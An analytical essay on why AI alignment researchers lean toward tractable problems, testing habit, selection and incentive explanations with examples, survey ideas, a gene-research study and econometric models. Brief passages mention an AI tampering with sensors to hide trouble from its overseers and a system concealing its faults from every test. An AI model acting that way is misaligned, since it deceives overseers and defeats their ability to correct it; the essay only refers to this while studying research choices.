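# Habit, selection or incentives: finding out why alignment researchers prefer tractable problems

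## What is claimed about tractable problems, and the three explanations

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, including systems more capable than the people who build them. It grew out of the worry that a very capable system with the wrong aims could do irreversible harm. The researchers work at AI companies, universities and non-profit institutes, and a fair number rely on short-term grants. Some look inside neural networks for the computations behind a behaviour, some train models to be honest or to follow a written specification, and a few prove theorems about idealised agents. Alignment is part of the larger field of AI safety, which also includes tests for dangerous abilities, methods for controlling untrusted models, and policy.

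People in the field disagree about how many of them work on the central problem, aligning a system smarter than its makers. *PSA: Almost nobody is directly working on superintelligent alignment* (2026), a forum post by two people who work on AI safety but not on alignment, lists only the Alignment Research Center (a theory group), probably one newly announced organisation, parts of Google DeepMind, and scattered academics and independents. A commenter put the number doing direct alignment work at "a few hundred" by also counting research on supervising models, on how training generalises and on interpretability. The commenter granted that far more investment had gone into incremental improvements than into methods that would keep working at any level of capability, and that several communities underrate such methods. So people roughly agree on where the effort goes, but disagree about whether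 that is a mistake and, if so, how it came about.

### The streetlighting charge

In December 2024, the alignment researcher John Wentworth posted *The Field of AI Alignment* on LessWrong, a forum where much of the field argues in public. The essay opens with an old joke about a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but searches for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. Wentworth argues that the large majority of AI safety researchers and activists are "streetlighting", or working where progress is easy rather than where the important answer is likely to lie. He also argues that the ideas that spread best in the field concern easy problems rather than "plausible bottlenecks to humanity's survival".

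As used here, a problem is tractable for a researcher if they can expect to make visible progress on it with the methods and time available, so the same problem can be tractable for one person and hopeless for another. Tractable problems tend to yield legible results, meaning ones whose quality an outsider such as a funder or a hiring panel can judge quickly.

Wentworth assumes that the field is streetlighting. He says that convincing doubters is not his goal and estimates that a proper case would take hundreds of pages. For arguments about particular research programmes, he refers readers to his earlier series and an essay by Nate Soares. He also grants, in a parenthesis, that his main mechanism would fill the field with people doing easy things even if those were the right things to do. His stories can therefore explain a leaning toward tractable problems without showing that anything is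 wrong with it. Critics need to show an excess preference, the part of the leaning that a sound comparison of expected value would not justify. Some researchers deny that there is much of one, since tractability is a good reason to choose a problem.

### Three causes

If there is an excess preference, three causes could produce it. They are easy to confuse, so they need fairly strict definitions.

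A habit is a tendency left by earlier work that persists when rewards and abilities no longer give the person a reason for it. For example, a researcher may have spent her doctorate on problems with a standard benchmark and a conference deadline. If she now has a long grant with no conditions and the skills for more open-ended work, but still chooses problems with a benchmark, she is acting out of habit. If she chose them because her next job depended on it, the cause would be an incentive, and if they were the only problems she knew how to work on, it would be a gap in her skills.

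Selection is a change in who is in the field, either through entry (who applies and is admitted) or through retention (who stays). It can shift what the field works on without anyone changing their mind.

Incentives are current rewards and penalties that change what a researcher chooses to work on. The same researcher would pick a different problem if the rewards were different.

### Alice, Bob and the funder

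Wentworth gives the most weight to his first story, which follows two newcomers who have just finished a computer science course at a mid-tier university. Both enter the field through MATS (a large mentored research fellowship), a similar programme or a short grant. Alice works on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when its overseers cannot check the answer. Bob works on debate, a scheme in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge. After a few months Alice understands much better why her problem is hard, sees that she is not making progress on it, and moves to technical governance. Bob has some toy results to show people and feels that he is making progress, so he continues, and funders keep paying him.

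This is selection through retention. The average shifts towards easier problems because one researcher leaves and the other stays, even though neither comes to prefer easier problems. Wentworth sketches two other endings for Alice, in which she makes no progress until she burns out, or funders see that she has produced nothing and stop paying her. A funder pushes her out only in the last of the three endings, so the field could lose researchers like her even if funders were perfectly patient.

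Alice's move counts as leaving the field only if the field is alignment. A study of AI safety as a whole would count her as someone who stayed and switched to something more tractable. Wentworth also stipulates that she was correct to see no traction. One commenter objected that nobody has proved either research direction hopeless, and that stopping at the first apparent hurdle is a common way for research to fail. If the commenter is right, Alice left because of a misjudgement.

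Funding also makes the explanations harder to separate, because a single rule can act through both selection and incentives. Suppose a funder renews only grants that have led to a paper. The rule removes researchers who have no paper, which is selection, and gives everyone who remains a reason to pick problems that yield papers, which is an incentive.

An invented example shows how the two effects combine. Of 100 grant holders, half work on hard problems and half on tractable ones, and 20% of the first group and 80% of the second publish within the grant period. If the rule takes everyone by surprise, 10 people on hard problems and 40 on tractable ones keep their grants. The share working on tractable problems rises from 50% to 80%, though nobody has changed topic. If 5 of the 10 on hard problems then switch to tractable ones to be safe next time, the share reaches 90%. Retention accounts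 for 30 percentage points of the rise and incentives for 10.

Now suppose the funder announces the rule on the first day, and 30 of the 50 people on hard problems switch at once, which alone raises the tractable share to 80%. With the same publication rates, 4 people on hard problems and 64 on tractable ones survive the renewal, so the tractable share rises to about 94%. This time incentives account for 30 points of the increase and retention for 14. The funder applies the same rule in both cases, and the field ends up looking much the same.

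The split matters to anyone who wants to undo the damage. If the funder drops the rule, the people who switched can switch back, but those who lost their grants have gone, and somebody would have to recruit others like them. If the switchers still have the skills to go back but don't once the reason for switching is gone, the rule has also created a habit.

Two commenters on the essay described both halves from their own experience. One had spent several months at a time attempting the hard version of the problem, alone and without funding, and had burned out each time. The other thought that nearly all junior researchers have reason to chase papers for longer than they should, and said he would have stopped sooner if short grants hadn't required visible progress. Their accounts are enough to show that both routes are real, but two people in a thread that attracted sympathisers can't show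 how many researchers take either.

Wentworth adds a special case, in which the head of an AI company needs a safety strategy and consults two prominent thinkers. One believes that alignment is very hard and incompatible with racing to build powerful AI. The other's views can be loosely read as permitting the race, and the company adopts a version that permits it even more freely. The executive is choosing a doctrine, so this is not yet selection as defined above. It becomes selection if the company then hires people who share the doctrine, and an incentive if existing staff change their projects to fit it.

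### Carol and the student clubs

Wentworth does not think selection explains everything, because he sees individual newcomers drift toward easier problems too. His example is Carol, who works on the same problem as Alice. Carol notices that an AI system might tamper with the sensors through which people observe it. In the extreme case, the tampering hides every sign of trouble, so people can no longer try something, see it fail and fix it. She wonders whether one could do without accurate sensors altogether, but within seconds she sees no place to start, flinches, and returns to something easier.

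Carol may justify working on an easier version of the problem by adding a simplifying assumption and saying the problem is impossible without it. She may also say that the easier version is useful marginal progress, or that her work is meant for near-term AI systems, which will then help with the harder problems. Wentworth thinks that most often she does not consider whether the work is justified, because the people around her treat it as useful.

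Wentworth never says that Carol's flinch comes from her training. It might be common to nearly everyone who faces a problem with no obvious first step, or it might be a lasting trait that Carol had before she was trained. Her story supports the habit explanation only if we also assume that earlier work taught her to drop such problems. Wentworth's remarks suggest an explanation based on ability instead, because he expects that people who can make progress on a hard problem will not flinch from it. The approval of Carol's friends, which keeps her where she is, also works as a small incentive.

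The third story explains why there are so many Carols. On Wentworth's account, the main channel into alignment in the years before he wrote was student clubs belonging to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The clubs drew fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates from fairly typical universities, and such people, he argues, lack the technical background to see footholds on the core problems. He puts the necessary level at roughly that of a physics postdoc, and would recruit accordingly. This is selection through entry. It operates on skill, however, and the students need have no special liking for easy problems. For someone with their training few of the hard problems are tractable in the first place. (People close to MATS dispute his picture of who the recruits are.)

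### Yudkowsky's earlier version

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made related claims two years earlier in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. Point 40 concerns "geniuses" with legible accomplishments in fields with tight feedback loops, where anyone can soon tell a good result from a bad one. Yudkowsky doubts that funders could buy good alignment work by paying such people $5 million each, and he gives three reasons. They "might not be able to do equally great work away from tight feedback loops". They chose a field where their talent would be legible, even if humanity needed it more elsewhere. And they probably lack whatever quality the work demands, because that quality is rare.

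The first reason is a doubt about transfer. It resembles the habit explanation, but "might not be able" refers to ability, while someone with a habit would keep looking for quick feedback even if they could do well without it. The second reason is a selection claim. People who care about legibility choose fields that offer it, so a funder who recruits from those fields also brings in that preference.

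Point 38 of the MIRI list comes closer to Alice and Bob. Yudkowsky writes that the field's real problems are out of reach and that it "has been selected to contain people who go to work in that field anyways". He says almost all of these people want problems on which they can "appear to succeed and publish a paper claiming success". If that gets them funded, he asks, why would they try something harder and fail? His explanation starts with selection and ends with incentives. He offers no data for either, and like Wentworth he writes as a critic with a strong view of which problems are the real ones.

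### Whether researchers flinch at all

In the comments on Wentworth's essay, one participant quoted the passage about Carol and asked whether this actually happens. He doubted it even on cynical assumptions, because the community rewards people who point out a new difficulty or argue that a problem is harder than it looked. By that reasoning, Carol would have gained more by writing up the sensor problem than by dropping it.

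One participant answered "Yes, absolutely" and said that five years earlier researchers had admitted more openly that the real problems were too hard, that they had to eat and have friends, and that they would therefore do something vaguely related to AI safety and see whether they could get money for it. This answer was meant to support the flinch, but it describes people who weighed their options and followed the rewards, with no reflex involved. Another participant had met between 100 and 200 people in AI safety over about two years and judged that the vast majority were doing tractable, legible or comfortable work. This is evidence that the preference exists, but it doesn't show what causes it.

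The doubter agreed that people sometimes choose problems largely because they are tractable, but he did not accept that researchers flinch or that they mislead their funders. He said that nearly all the alignment researchers he knew claimed to be working on the main problem, and that about 90% of them were doing work that looked good by that standard. He granted that researchers he did not know were probably somewhat worse, and that academia and MATS might be very different. The two impressions are compatible, since work can be comfortable and still look good. Each rests on one person's acquaintances and judgement of quality.

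His sharper objection was that if his friends were merely flinching, Wentworth ought to be able to talk them out of their research programmes, and he was fairly sure that Wentworth could not. Wentworth had tried to pre-empt this objection by writing that anyone argued out of one rationalization will promptly find another. But that reply lets a researcher's good reasons count as further evidence of flinching. A defender of the idea tried to make it more specific. He suggested that someone attached to the plan of keeping an AI system confined may come to deny that the system could ever be vastly more capable than people, and will then miss the flaws in other plans that depend on the same denial. This version at least predicts that a researcher's blind spots should cluster around one protected belief, though nobody in the exchange offered a test of it.

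Another participant reported that researchers who hear why their approach falls short seldom deny the difficulty. They answer that the work is still valuable as part of a larger solution or a step toward a better one. The participant who defended the flinch explanation partly agreed with them. He thought the alignment field of 2024 would eventually solve the real problems by collectively working on tractable ones, but far too slowly to finish before powerful AI arrives.

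## Checking that there is a bias to explain

A preference for tractable problems may be sensible. The expected value of research depends on how much a solution would matter, how likely the researcher is to find one, and how many other people are already looking. Effective altruists call these importance, tractability and neglectedness. *Understanding and evaluating EA's cause prioritisation*, a thesis chapter on the framework, uses "scale" for the first. Someone who weighs all three may well pick the easier problem.

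Suppose a researcher can work on either of two problems. Solving problem T would be worth 1, and she has a 50% chance of solving it, so T is worth 0.5 in expectation. Solving problem H would be worth 10. If her chance of solving it is 4%, H is worth 0.4 and she should choose T. If her chance is 8%, H is worth 0.8 and choosing T would be an error. H becomes the better choice once her chance exceeds 5%. Nobody can say with any confidence whether her chance of solving a problem that no one has solved is 4% or 8%, so in this example we can't tell whether choosing T reflects good judgement or bias.

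For a whole field, the excess preference is the share of researchers working on tractable problems minus the share that a sound comparison would put there. Suppose that eight of ten teams work on tractable problems. This example assumes that each team can have its own problem like T but there is only one H, that the teams on H succeed or fail independently, and that a second solution to H adds nothing. If each team has a 4% chance on H, even the first team there adds only 0.4, so all ten should work on tractable problems. The excess preference is then minus 20 percentage points, meaning too many people are on the hard problem. At 8%, the first team on H adds 0.8, the second about 0.74, and the gain stays above 0.5 until the seventh. Six teams should then work on H and four on tractable problems, so the excess is 40 points.

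Crowding can matter just as much. If there were only one T, a second team on it would add 0.25, and nine of the ten teams should be on H whether the chance there was 4% or 8%. The excess would be 70 points. So people who agree about how hard H is can still disagree about bias, because some think the tractable problems are many and separately useful while others think they are few and already crowded.

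Critics often deny that the easy problem has any value of its own. *Focus on the Hardest Part First*, a LessWrong post, considers a goal that requires solving several problems, one of which may be too hard. If nobody ever solves the hard one, all the effort on the easy ones is wasted, and quick feedback makes it easy to keep working on them anyway. Suppose T pays off only if somebody also solves H, and there is a 10% chance that anybody will. T is then worth 0.05, and H is the better choice even at 4%, as long as someone can be relied on to do the easy part later. The post makes an exception for easy work that helps with the hard part or shows how hard it is. A commenter objected that when one part is a mess with no obvious starting point, people should first examine what they are trying to achieve, and expected that they would rarely still find good reason to attack the mess.

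### The case that researchers are choosing well

In a later review of *The Field of AI Alignment*, one forum member wrote that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is "correct prioritization by tractability", though he granted that streetlighting is sometimes a problem. A commenter in the original thread made the argument more fully. Theorists disagree about which parts of alignment are hard. The lists of core problems that Wentworth links to all differ, and Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, once published 27 points of disagreement with Yudkowsky. Most people must therefore be wrong about the central problem, and anyone who sticks to a wrong view of it may spend years on an irrelevant problem or a doomed approach. The commenter guessed that such stubbornness had harmed the field about as much as streetlighting, and mentioned the leading research programmes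 of 2018 that have since made little progress.

This argument lowers the estimate for H. If a researcher has an 8% chance of solving H, but there is only a 50% chance that H is the problem that matters, her chance of solving the problem that matters falls back to 4%, and she should work on T.

Another commenter drew on the history of AI. For years, sceptics said that neural networks only matched surface patterns and that work on them was no progress toward real intelligence. They were wrong, and the commenter concluded that progress on a hard problem often doesn't look like an attack on its core. He added that at least 90% of the papers at a leading machine learning conference were useless for building general AI, yet the field still moved alarmingly fast. Wentworth replied that he could accept 90% of the work being bad, but that in alignment the most popular work was bad too. The commenter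 answered that popularity had been a poor guide in AI as well, since many academics had disliked GPT-2, an early language model that proved very important.

Wentworth also proposed testing whether the work would still be relevant once the rest of the problem was solved, after several things had changed in unpredictable ways in the process. He thought that most alignment work on current machine learning methods would fail it. The test is useful for judging a research plan, but applying it requires predicting what a solution would look like, and people disagree about that.

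The participant who expected piecemeal work to succeed too late said that alignment, unlike most science, has a deadline and requires concepts that nobody has yet, for instance about how a mind holds values and what happens to them when the mind rewrites itself. If piecemeal work takes 50 years to reach those concepts and the deadline is in ten, the work on T was worth less than it seemed.

The deadline can also count in favour of tractable work. One commenter argued that if powerful AI is five years away or less, only work within current methods has a realistic chance of being adopted in time, since mainstream AI will not take up a new approach overnight. A new theory of minds that arrives too late would help no more than an incremental fix that fails. Whether the deadline favours tractable work depends on how long each kind of work would take, and neither side has offered more than a judgement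 about that.

Agreeing that the hard problem is still open does not settle whether there is a bias either. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for staff at the AI company Anthropic, defends the view in its title but also describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned". A second reviewer of Wentworth's essay found much of it insightful but still thought people can do great alignment work by following their curiosity and taste, without trying to solve "the problem" directly. On that view, distance from a supposed central problem is the wrong thing to measure.

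### Counting papers and people

The observed share looks like the easier half of the calculation. The best public source for it is the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), in which Arb Research sorts papers and posts from December 2024 to November 2025 into research agendas. The team went through alignment preprints, every post on the Alignment Forum and a year of Twitter, and kept about 700 of more than 2,000 links. They spent around two hours on each entry.

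The map lists 44 outputs on sparse coding, a technique for splitting a network's internal activity into interpretable features, and 57 on attacks that probe how current models misbehave. It lists 10 on agent foundations, the search for a mathematical account of agency, and 4 on "tiling agents", the study of how an aligned system could modify itself without losing its alignment. The broader headings total 202 outputs for interpretability, 183 for evaluations and 65 for theory, with some double counting because a paper can belong to several agendas.

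Those figures seem to support the critics, but they depend heavily on how the work is classified. If only theory counts as work on hard problems, 65 of the 450 outputs in these three groups qualify, or 14%, but if interpretability counts too, the share rises to 59%. Wentworth said in the comments that interpretability came much closer than other work to his idea of a healthy field, though he thought 90% of it was poor. He would presumably want to go through the 202 interpretability outputs one by one, and someone with a different view of alignment would divide them differently.

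Counting people instead of papers gives a different result again. The map lists more than 500 full-time workers on "iterative alignment", which is how most AI companies adjust their models' behaviour after training, but only 18 outputs. Companies do not publish most of this work, so a count of papers makes it look smaller than sparse coding. The head counts are also very rough. For example, the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates on its companion website that between 2 and 20 people work on weak-to-strong generalization, which studies how weaker models can supervise stronger ones.

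The bigger difficulty is that legible work is easier to find. The Arb team say they try to include early and illegible work but fail, and "mostly capture legible work on legible problems". Someone who spends two years confused about the foundations of agency and publishes nothing will be missing from the map, as will work that circulates only in private documents. The map would therefore show a leaning toward tractable problems even in a field that had none. A commenter from AE Studio, whose research the map covers, also reported that three entries had correct links but invented titles, and that a listed critique did not exist. Such errors hardly change the totals, but they matter to anyone classifying papers by title.

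The website also sorts agendas by the core problem that each would help with if it succeeded. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* counts 24 agendas for the difficulty of specifying human values and 6 for corrigibility, the problem of building a system that doesn't resist correction. This sorting is closer to what the critics care about because it is based on the purpose of the work. But the counts don't show how many people work on each agenda, which may be two or two hundred. The assignments are also the team's best guesses, and the list of core problems comes from one view of the field.

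### Asking experts, and rating proposals blind

To tell whether there is a bias, we also need to know what share of research tractable problems would get under a sound comparison, which we can't learn by counting papers. One way to estimate that share is to ask specialists to rate each research area for importance and tractability, then check whether people work in the areas with high ratings. An area that rates highly on both but has few people working in it may well be neglected.

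The raters, however, come from the field whose judgement is in doubt. If selection or habit has made them prefer tractable problems, their ratings will reflect that preference, and the survey will show no excess. People also know some areas much better than others. In *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), a second map of the field, a postdoctoral researcher warns that the list is probably biased toward the areas they have most experience in. A survey could ask outsiders instead, but few outsiders know enough to say whether a line of alignment theory has any chance of succeeding.

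Averaging experts' estimates can also make a disagreement look like a bias. Suppose half the experts put the chance of solving H at 4% and half at 8%. The average of 6% makes H worth 0.6, which puts it ahead of T, yet half the experts would choose T and could defend that choice. A reader who saw only the average would conclude that they were biased, when they simply had a different estimate. A survey should at least report how many raters think each choice is right, and whether people rate their own area higher than others do.

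Blind rating of proposals more closely reflects the decisions researchers make. An investigator would ask researchers to write up several projects they had seriously considered, including the ones they turned down. Raters would estimate how much each project's success would matter and how likely someone with the stated skills would be to achieve it. They would not know who wrote each proposal or which one the writer chose. If researchers regularly passed over projects the raters valued more and chose ones with quicker or more visible results, there would be something to explain. Hiding names and track records also keeps raters from favouring people who already have legible results.

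Even so, a good proposal for a hard problem may be vague, because much of the work is figuring out what the problem is. Raters who mark down vagueness will repeat the preference they are meant to detect. Blind rating also misses ideas like Carol's, which she dropped within seconds and would never have written up. It can show how people choose between projects they can describe, but Wentworth raised a broader question.

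### A field where importance can be scored

Biologists, unlike alignment researchers, can score the importance of a problem without relying on anyone's opinion of it. Biomedical research concentrates on about 2,000 of the roughly 19,000 human genes that code for proteins. The New York Times (2018) reported that about 5,400 had never had a paper devoted to them. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues, 2018) combined data from 36 sources to investigate why.

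They gathered 430 chemical, physical and biological features per gene, computed from gene sequences or taken from genome-wide experiments. Using the 12,948 genes with complete data, they trained a model to predict how many publications a gene had and tested it on held-out genes. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean the same order. A model using only fifteen of the features reached 0.61. These included the amount of RNA and protein that a gene produces in various tissues, the gene's length, and its sensitivity to mutations. Researchers had already suspected that each of these affected how easily a gene could be studied with older methods.

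Past research also mattered. The 16% of genes that researchers had reported on by 1991 accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. When Stoeger and colleagues added the number of publications on related genes in other species, such as mice and flies, to the model, the correlation rose to 0.87.

They used two measures of a gene's importance: whether it is sensitive to mutations that stop it working, and whether it turns up in genome-wide association studies, which scan many people's genomes for variants linked to a trait or disease. The most studied genes were three to five times more likely than the least studied to count as important by these measures, but received 13 times as much attention. Funding followed a similar pattern. The gene features, together with the history of research on related genes, predicted spending by the US National Institutes of Health with a correlation of 0.70.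 Adding 3,176 features on known links to disease raised the correlation only to 0.73.

The gap between 13 and three to five does not prove an excess preference, because the two figures measure different things and a sound comparison would also favour genes that are easier to study. Nor are all the features that predict attention matters of convenience, since sensitivity to mutations is a sign of importance. Better evidence comes from the neglected genes that look promising today. Stoeger and colleagues looked for genes with strong genetic evidence of importance, good prospects for experiments and a counterpart in a simple laboratory organism. They found no strong correlation between these properties and the attention a gene received. They argue that the features guiding research made experiments easier in the 1980s and 1990s. Neither importance nor present-day tractability explains such a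 preference. In a published reply to a reviewer of a later study, *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, the researchers again say that the choice of genes does not reflect biological importance, as measured by genome-wide data.

Choosing a neglected gene may also hurt a scientist's career. Stoeger and colleagues mention an "increased career risk" for junior scientists. In an interview in Science Connected Magazine, *Most of the Human Genome Isn’t Being Actively Studied*, Stoeger says that those who work on little-studied biology are less likely to become principal investigators, the scientists who run their own laboratories. One press account reports that over two decades, junior researchers who focused on the least studied genes were 50% less likely to end up running a lab. But researchers who chose different genes may also have differed in other ways, such as the standing of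 the lab that trained them, so the comparison is weak evidence that the choice of gene hurt their careers. It also doesn't show how many others stayed with familiar genes out of fear for their careers.

The gene study makes it plausible that researchers in a large, well-funded field can keep an outdated preference for decades. It gives no estimate for alignment, where nobody has a complete list of the problems or an experiment that scores them all the same way. An investigator studying alignment can only state the assumptions and report how the excess preference changes with them, as in the example of the ten teams.

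### When the tools change

Genes that were hard to study in 1985 may be easy to study now. In alignment, which problems are tractable can change within a year or two, partly because AI systems have begun to do some of the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents propose training methods and data to reduce 10 kinds of failure in language models, including deception, flattery of users and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules). The agents' best methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted and largely preserved the models' general abilities.

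Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks already measure, because it is otherwise hard to tell whether automated research is making progress. They therefore had a reason for a choice that looks like streetlighting. But their results concern failures people can already detect, and offer little evidence about a system that hides its faults from every available test.

Tools like these can change which problem is the better choice. Suppose they raise the researcher's chance of solving T from 50% to 90%. T is then worth 0.9, which is more than H is worth even with an 8% chance of success, so choosing T would be right this year even if it was a mistake last year. If a growing share of papers deals with measurable failures, the cause may be better tools rather than a change in researchers' habits, in who works in the field or in what funders reward.

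The same tools can also make her contribution to T very small. If agents working alone would have an 85% chance of solving T, and her help raises this to 90%, she adds only 0.05 and should move to H even at 4%. The number of papers on tractable problems could then rise steeply while the share of people who ought to work on them falls. Anyone comparing 2024 with 2026 needs to count researchers' time separately from what agents produce, and to recalculate that share for each year.

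## What each cause predicts and why a snapshot cannot decide

Suppose 80 of 100 alignment researchers work on tractable problems, when a sound comparison would lead us to expect 65. The excess of 15 could come from habit, selection or incentives, and the count would be the same in each case. Economists and statisticians faced this problem long ago with records of accidents and unemployment, and they worked out which further observations help.

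### State dependence and heterogeneity

People who have been unemployed are more likely than others to be unemployed again. In *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (1981), the economist James Heckman gave two explanations for patterns like this. One is state dependence, in which being unemployed changes a person's preferences, or the prices and constraints they face, so that they later behave differently from an otherwise identical person who was not unemployed. The other is heterogeneity, in which people already differed in ways nobody measured. Past unemployment then has no effect of its own, and it predicts later unemployment only because the people who experienced it were already more likely to lose their jobs. Heckman called this misleading pattern "spurious state dependence".

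The two explanations have different consequences for policy. If unemployment does lasting damage, a short-term jobs programme can lower unemployment for years afterwards, but if some people are just more prone to it, the benefit ends with the programme. Similarly, a fellowship that gave newcomers hard first projects would change their later work only if first projects themselves influence what researchers do later.

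Heckman illustrates the possibilities with urns of red and black balls. Each person draws from their own urn every year, and a red ball means that the event happens, which here would be choosing a tractable problem. If all the urns have the same mix and every ball goes back, past draws don't help predict the next one. If the urns differ from the start, a person's past draws give evidence about their mix, though no draw changes it. Under state dependence, everyone starts with the same mix, but each red draw adds more red balls. Heckman also describes an urn in which someone replaces a random portion of the balls each year, whatever colour was drawn. Past draws then help with prediction, but older draws help less. A researcher whose tastes drift for reasons unrelated to her work would fit this case.

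Early studies of accidents tried to separate these possibilities by counting each person's accidents. They failed, and in 1951 the statisticians Bates and Neyman showed that the task requires each person's history over time. The Arb Research map of a single year's alignment papers doesn't include such histories.

### A model of one researcher's choice

In Heckman's own model, a woman takes a job in a given year if she expects a better life from working than from not working. A simplified version fits research topics. A researcher picks a tractable problem when

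a + h × (last choice was tractable) + b × (reward for legible results) + chance > 0

The first term, a, is her lasting personal leaning, which is positive if she tends toward tractable problems and negative if toward hard ones. The second term adds h if her last problem was tractable and nothing if it was hard. In the third term, the reward is how much more her funder or employer gives for legible results than for illegible ones, and b is how strongly she responds to it. Chance covers everything else, such as a conversation at a conference. In the examples below, chance is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. If the other terms add up to 0.8, she picks a tractable problem unless chance is below −0.8, which happens 10% of the time. If they add up to zero, she picks a tractable problem half the time.

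Selection has no term of its own because it changes which values of a are present in the field, not what any researcher chooses. A large a isn't necessarily a bias.

Any real estimate of h, the habit term, would include more than habit. *Identification of Average Marginal Effects in Fixed Effects Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2021) separates shoppers' lasting tastes from state dependence in their repeat purchases of a brand, and counts both buying habits and the cost of switching brands as state dependence. In research, a tractable project also teaches skills that make the next one easier, and a researcher who builds on those skills may be choosing sensibly. Heckman attributed 49% of the state dependence he estimated to the higher wages that come with work experience, and he stressed that finding state dependence does not prove that people are short-sighted.

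### How lasting differences can look like habit

Suppose 200 researchers have no habit (h = 0) and rewards have no effect. Half of them pick tractable problems 90% of the time (a = 0.8) and half do so 30% of the time (a = −0.4). Last year, 90 of the first hundred and 30 of the second chose a tractable problem, for a total of 120.

This year, 81 of the 90 people from the first group (90%) pick a tractable problem again, as do 9 of the 30 from the second group (30%). So 90 of the 120, or 75%, repeat their choice. The other 80 researchers chose a hard problem last year. Ten of them are from the first group, and 9 of those now pick a tractable problem, as do 21 of the 70 from the second group. So 30 of the 80, or 37.5%, switch to a tractable problem.

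Working on a tractable problem has no effect here on what a researcher chooses next. Last year's choice predicts this year's only because it indicates which group the researcher belongs to. Someone who saw only the totals would wrongly conclude that working on a tractable problem doubles a person's chance of choosing one next time.

A field with real habits could produce the same two years of data. Suppose all 200 researchers are identical, with a = −0.25 and h = 0.75. Each then picks a tractable problem 75% of the time after a tractable one and 37.5% of the time after a hard one. If 120 start on tractable problems, 90 stay and 30 of the other 80 join them, so the total remains 120. Surveying more researchers over the same two years would not help. *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences* (Manski, 1992) describes the separation of statistical problems from identification problems.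 A larger sample reduces statistical error, but when two explanations imply the same data, choosing between them requires a different kind of data or a further assumption.

In this example, a third year of choices would be enough to tell fixed leanings from habit. Among researchers who have worked on one tractable and one hard problem, 48% of those in the field with fixed leanings pick a tractable problem in the third year, whichever came first. In the field with habits, 75% do if the tractable problem came second, and 37.5% if it came first. So if the order of past choices makes a difference, fixed leanings can't fully explain the choices. *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (2026) describes a more general test based on order, but warns that failing it does not show why order matters. Drifting tastes or a run of connected chance events would have a similar effect to habit.

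The test can also miss a real habit. Heckman notes a special case in which each draw, red or black, adds the same number of balls of the colour drawn. If every urn starts with one ball of each colour and gains one per draw, a person who has drawn one red and one black, in either order, has a 50% chance of drawing red next. Every sequence of draws is then as likely as it would be in a population where each person has a fixed chance of red and those chances are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. If hard and tractable projects reinforced themselves equally in this way, researchers' records would not reveal the habit, however many years they covered.

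Ignoring lasting differences can cause large errors with real data too. Heckman studied 198 married American women aged 45 to 59, about 80% of whom had worked in all or none of three successive years. When he left out unmeasured differences between them, the estimated effect of recent work on current employment was 1.46 on his model's scale. When he allowed for them, it was 0.136, about a tenth as large. With the same allowance, he found no convincing effect of recent work among women aged 30 to 44. A study of researchers that ignores lasting differences will also tend to overstate the effect of habit, though not necessarily by the same factor.

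Even Heckman's corrected figure depends on an assumption he could not test, that the unmeasured differences influence choices but past choices do not influence them. Alignment research could easily violate this assumption. A year of quick results might give a researcher a lasting taste for them, and a statistician might then mistake that taste for one the researcher had from the start. *Individual Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, a history of the problem, ends with a "disturbing conclusion": the effects of past experience cannot be separated from other unobserved differences without ad hoc assumptions. *Sufficient Statistics for Markovian Feedback Processes and Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2025) works out how many periods of data are needed to separate the two within a particular family of models. In both papers, separating them requires assumptions about how people choose as well as data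 on past choices. Changing the conditions under which researchers choose can replace some of those assumptions.

### Three fields that look the same

Imagine three fields of 100 researchers, each with 80 people on tractable problems and each with only one cause at work.

In the selection field, nobody has habits or responds to rewards. The admissions panel admitted 80 people who pick tractable problems 90% of the time and 20 who pick them 40% of the time. So 72 of the first group and 8 of the second work on tractable problems.

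In the habit field, everyone has the same leaning and ignores rewards. People pick a tractable problem 90% of the time after a tractable one and 40% of the time after a hard one (a = −0.2 and h = 1). Mentors give 80 of every 100 newcomers a tractable first project. When the newcomers later choose for themselves, 72 of those 80 and 8 of the other 20 pick a tractable problem.

In the incentive field, everyone has the same leaning and no habits. Without a reward for legible results, they would pick tractable problems 65% of the time (a = 0.3). The reward adds 0.3 to the sum and raises the figure to 80%.

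Now make one change at a time. The table gives the expected number of researchers out of 100 who choose a tractable problem afterwards.

| Change | Selection field | Habit field | Incentive field |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 1. The reward for legible results ends, and the same people stay | 80 | 80 | 65 |
| 2. A coin toss assigns each newcomer's first project, and they choose the next one | 80 | 65 | 80 |
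| 3. The panel admits equal numbers of people with each leaning, with training and rewards unchanged | 65 | 80 | 80 |

The third change has no effect on the habit and incentive fields because all their applicants have the same leaning, so it doesn't matter whom the panel picks. The coin toss also lets us compare people by their first assignment, which is more direct than comparing totals. In the habit field, 90% of the people assigned a tractable first project choose a tractable one next, compared with 40% of those assigned a hard one. In the other two fields, both groups choose tractable projects at the same rate.

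### When a real field would not behave so cleanly

If habit is the cause, ending a reward should leave the field unchanged, because habits can outlast what people get from them. *Habits in Dual Process Models* (2023) describes an experiment in which people used to eating popcorn at the cinema ate as much of it stale as fresh, though they disliked the stale popcorn. But researchers might also carry on as before because they have promised a funder results or doubt that the new policy will last. For a year or two, they would seem to be acting from habit when they were responding to incentives. A funder also can't end every reward, since colleagues may go on admiring quick results. And some people may leave when the reward changes, so selection would affect the result too.

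Randomly assigned first projects affect more than habits. A newcomer who gets a tractable project may publish a paper, which may get her a job at a company that rewards publishing more. Her later choices then depend on the random assignment even if she formed no habit. Newcomers who dislike their assigned project may also quit, and the two groups would then no longer be comparable.

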